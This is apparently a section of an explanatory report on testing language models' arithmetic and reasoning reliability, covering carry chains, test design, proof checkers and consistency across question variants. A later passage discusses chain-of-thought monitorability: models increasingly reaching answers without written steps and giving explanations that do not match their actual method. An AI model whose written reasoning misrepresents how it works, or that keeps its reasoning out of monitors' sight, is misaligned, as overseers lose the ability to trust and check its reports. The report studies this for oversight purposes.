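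Long chains of carries hardly ever occur in random sums, so someone who adds only random numbers can ignore them. But everyday numbers aren't random. Two shares of a whole always produce a chain. When 34.1627% and 65.8373% are added to make 100%, for example, the carry from the last column passes through all five of the others. A model could therefore pass a large test of random sums and still fail at checking whether percentages add up.

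### Choosing cases that tell the views apart

A tester can build the rare cases instead of waiting for them. To make a five-column chain, choose five neighbouring digits of the first number at random and subtract each from 9 to get the digit below it. The column to the right then decides whether a carry enters. These two sums differ in a single digit:

- 23,416,284 + 16,583,751 = 40,000,035
- 23,416,234 + 16,583,751 = 39,999,985

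A model that follows the column method should get both sums in a pair right unless it makes an error. One that looks only a column or two ahead, or estimates the carry, can't reliably tell the two sums apart before it writes the first digit, so it will often start both answers with the same digit and get one wrong. Even a model that guessed separately each time would get both first digits right in only a quarter of pairs, giving it about a one in a million chance of getting ten pairs right.

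If the model fails, the tester still has to find out why, because eight-digit numbers and answers full of zeros may cause errors by themselves. Comparison groups help to separate these causes.

| Group of sums | What a failure mainly in this group suggests |
|---|---|
| Pairs with a five-column chain, with and without a carry entering | The model estimates carries or looks only part of the way |
| Sums of the same length in which no column adds up to 9 or 10 | The model matches the wrong digits |
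| The same sums with an extra zero in front of each number | The model's skill depends on a familiar layout |
| The same sums asked several times | If the answers vary, the model slips |

Dividing 300 sums among four groups makes the error estimate for each group less precise. If the model gets all 75 sums in a group right, the tester can be confident only that its error rate there is below about 4%, compared with 1% when all 300 are of one kind. Dividing them is still worthwhile for most purposes, because the large random test has almost no chance of revealing a gap in the carry rule. The groups also cover only the faults that someone has thought of, and none of them tests repeated digits, for instance.

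### Major theorems and plain sums

Models in 2026 do mathematics far beyond school arithmetic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Yet in February 2026, Bie and colleagues found that leading models made mistakes when adding two numbers.

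Bie and colleagues point out that people learn arithmetic first and build advanced mathematics on it, so the combination looks strange. They don't think it is a contradiction, and there are several possible explanations.

Part of the puzzle is that the studies tested different models under different conditions. Bie and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and asked for just the answer. The strongest models in Mohsenvand's test were newer and could write out their reasoning. They did far better but still got some 1,000-digit sums wrong, so these differences can't fully explain the puzzle.

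A model searching for a proof also has to succeed only once. If one in 100 of its attempts is valid and a computer throws out the failures, it has a 95% chance of producing a proof in 300 attempts. When a model gets 99 sums out of 100 right, someone who asks it for one sum and can't check the answer still has a 1% chance of getting a wrong one. People remember the first model's proof and the second model's mistake, even though the second model succeeds far more often.

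The tasks may also make different demands. One good idea can shorten a proof, but a 1,000-digit sum requires getting a thousand small steps right. Some people are similarly uneven, like Dowker's university student who was good at school mathematics but not at borrowing in subtraction. If so, a model could have much of the conceptual knowledge that advanced mathematics requires and still be unreliable at a long procedure.

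A sceptic could reply that the model recombines fragments of proofs it has read, as Dziri and colleagues argued for multiplication. If the theorem is new, the model didn't memorize the whole proof, but it may have memorized many of the pieces. Human mathematicians also reuse pieces of old proofs, so the sceptic needs to explain what they do that the model doesn't. The first two explanations probably account for much of the puzzle, and neither depends on whether the model understands anything.

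### What an outside check settles

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If it accepts a proof, readers can trust the theorem without trusting the model that wrote the proof, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Similarly, a program that adds two numbers can run correctly on numbers that the model miscopied from the question. The model can also miscopy the program's result, as sometimes happened in the tests by Bie and colleagues.

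A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether the model understood the problem, tried thousands of combinations or got lucky. A passed check is therefore evidence about that theorem only, and each new proof needs its own check. If a model keeps producing valid proofs of new theorems, that is evidence of a general ability in that area of mathematics, but it doesn't show how the ability works.

Simpler checks detect some mistakes and miss others. Casting out nines, an old way of checking sums, reduces each number to a single digit by repeatedly adding its digits. For 457 + 568, the two numbers reduce to 7 and 1, so the answer should reduce to 8, and 1025 does. If the solver drops one carry and writes 1015, the answer reduces to 7, which reveals the mistake. The check catches any single dropped carry in the same way.

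Casting out nines never catches a misaligned number, because a zero on the end doesn't change the sum of the digits. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. The digits of both answers reduce to 6. A rough estimate of the size would catch this mistake, so the two checks together are much better than either alone.

Self-correction by a model is a poor substitute for an outside check. When Panda and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its final answers was right, rather than just the first, average accuracy rose by only about 0.03 percentage points. The models may have corrected errors while working, but they almost never replaced a wrong final answer with the right one.

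### Right once and right every time

A model that can solve a problem may still not solve it reliably. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested reliability with questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times.

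The usual score is the share of all answers that are right. The strict score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers and no wrong ones. If a model answers question j correctly c_j times out of six, its strict score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each bracket is the number of ways to choose four answers. A model that gets one of a family's 24 answers wrong scores 96% by the usual measure and 33% by the strict one.

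The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their strict scores averaged 86%. Some drop was inevitable, since one wrong answer out of 16 is enough to fail. If mistakes had been equally likely on every question, the average would have fallen to about 60%, but they fell mostly on a few questions. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a family of four questions, it usually made them all on one question and got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A model's success on three closely related questions is therefore only limited evidence that it will get the fourth right.

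Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in seeing what was in an image. People got 91% of the original questions right, answering each once, but the researchers didn't test whether the same person would be right every time.

The mathematical and symbolic questions are closer to this report's subject, although only 3 of those 40 families were plain arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on this group was 98.3% at its highest reasoning setting and 57.2% at its low setting, where it averaged 14 tokens of reasoning per question across the whole test. Gemini 4 Neon's score fell only from 97.5% to 95.8%, but it still averaged 787 tokens at its low setting. Companies count these tokens differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a test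 at a high setting is weak evidence that the same model can be trusted at a low one.

About 8% of wrong answers came from models answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. This looks like procedural imitation. The percentage is approximate because another language model classified the mistakes.

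### When the steps are missing

A written solution can serve as an argument for its answer. Panda and colleagues used a program to check such solutions, accepting a step if its value followed from the model's own earlier values. A reader who checks every step this way and confirms that none is missing can trust the answer, even if the model found it in some other way.

A check of a model's working should include the final answer, because it can differ from the result of the steps. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Steps can also be free of errors but not help the model reach the answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each part of a model's working improves its chance of reaching the right answer.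 On one competition problem, the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long stretch of reasoning that brought it no closer to the answer, and then most likely guessed.

Written steps can also be used as a record of how the model got its answer, but this is becoming less safe. The steps are most likely to reflect the real calculation when the model can't solve the problem without them. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published results suggesting that fewer problems now meet this condition. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening faster than the team had expected.

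*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The headline compares this ability to mental arithmetic. The best model tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

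This trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training also reason better without written steps. Some changes to a network's design also improve reasoning without written steps.

Even if GPT-6 Astra can solve a competition problem without written working, it may not be able to add two very long numbers that way, since the competition problem may need far fewer steps. A valid proof is still valid if the model could have solved the problem without writing it. But when a model's explanation doesn't match the method it used, it is harder to predict where that method will fail. Someone who believed Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 would expect it to add numbers of any length in the same way, but the method researchers found inside it doesn't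 guarantee that.

### Questions without an answer key

A computer can supply the right answer to any sum, and Kelly and colleagues likewise limited their test to answers they could mark objectively. Someone who asks a model whether a contract is fair, or which of two treatments suits a patient, often has no answer key to check the response against.

The sampling problem is worse for these questions. A tester can calculate how often five neighbouring columns add up to 9, but not how often an unusual combination of facts will turn up in contracts. A fluent explanation is no better as evidence here than in arithmetic, and it is harder to test. The researchers who traced Claude's addition knew what the column method would look like inside the network, but there is no agreed procedure for judging fairness, so they would not have a similar pattern to look for.

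Some of the methods still work in a weaker form. A tester may know how an answer should change without knowing what it should be. Swapping the names of the two parties to a contract shouldn't affect a judgement of whether it is fair, just as swapping the numbers in 38 + 57 shouldn't affect the sum. Doubling the penalty for one party might change the judgement. But a model can pass such a test by being consistently wrong, as Benny was with his faulty rules for decimals. People can also check parts of an answer, such as a calculation or a quotation, but this doesn't test the judgement that combines them.

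Error rates in arithmetic don't carry over to other tasks, and it isn't clear in which direction they would mislead. They may make models look worse than they are elsewhere, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while an argument can still be sound if one sentence is weak. They may also make models look better, because developers can easily find mistakes in sums and train models to avoid them. Mistakes of judgement are harder to find, so more of them may remain.
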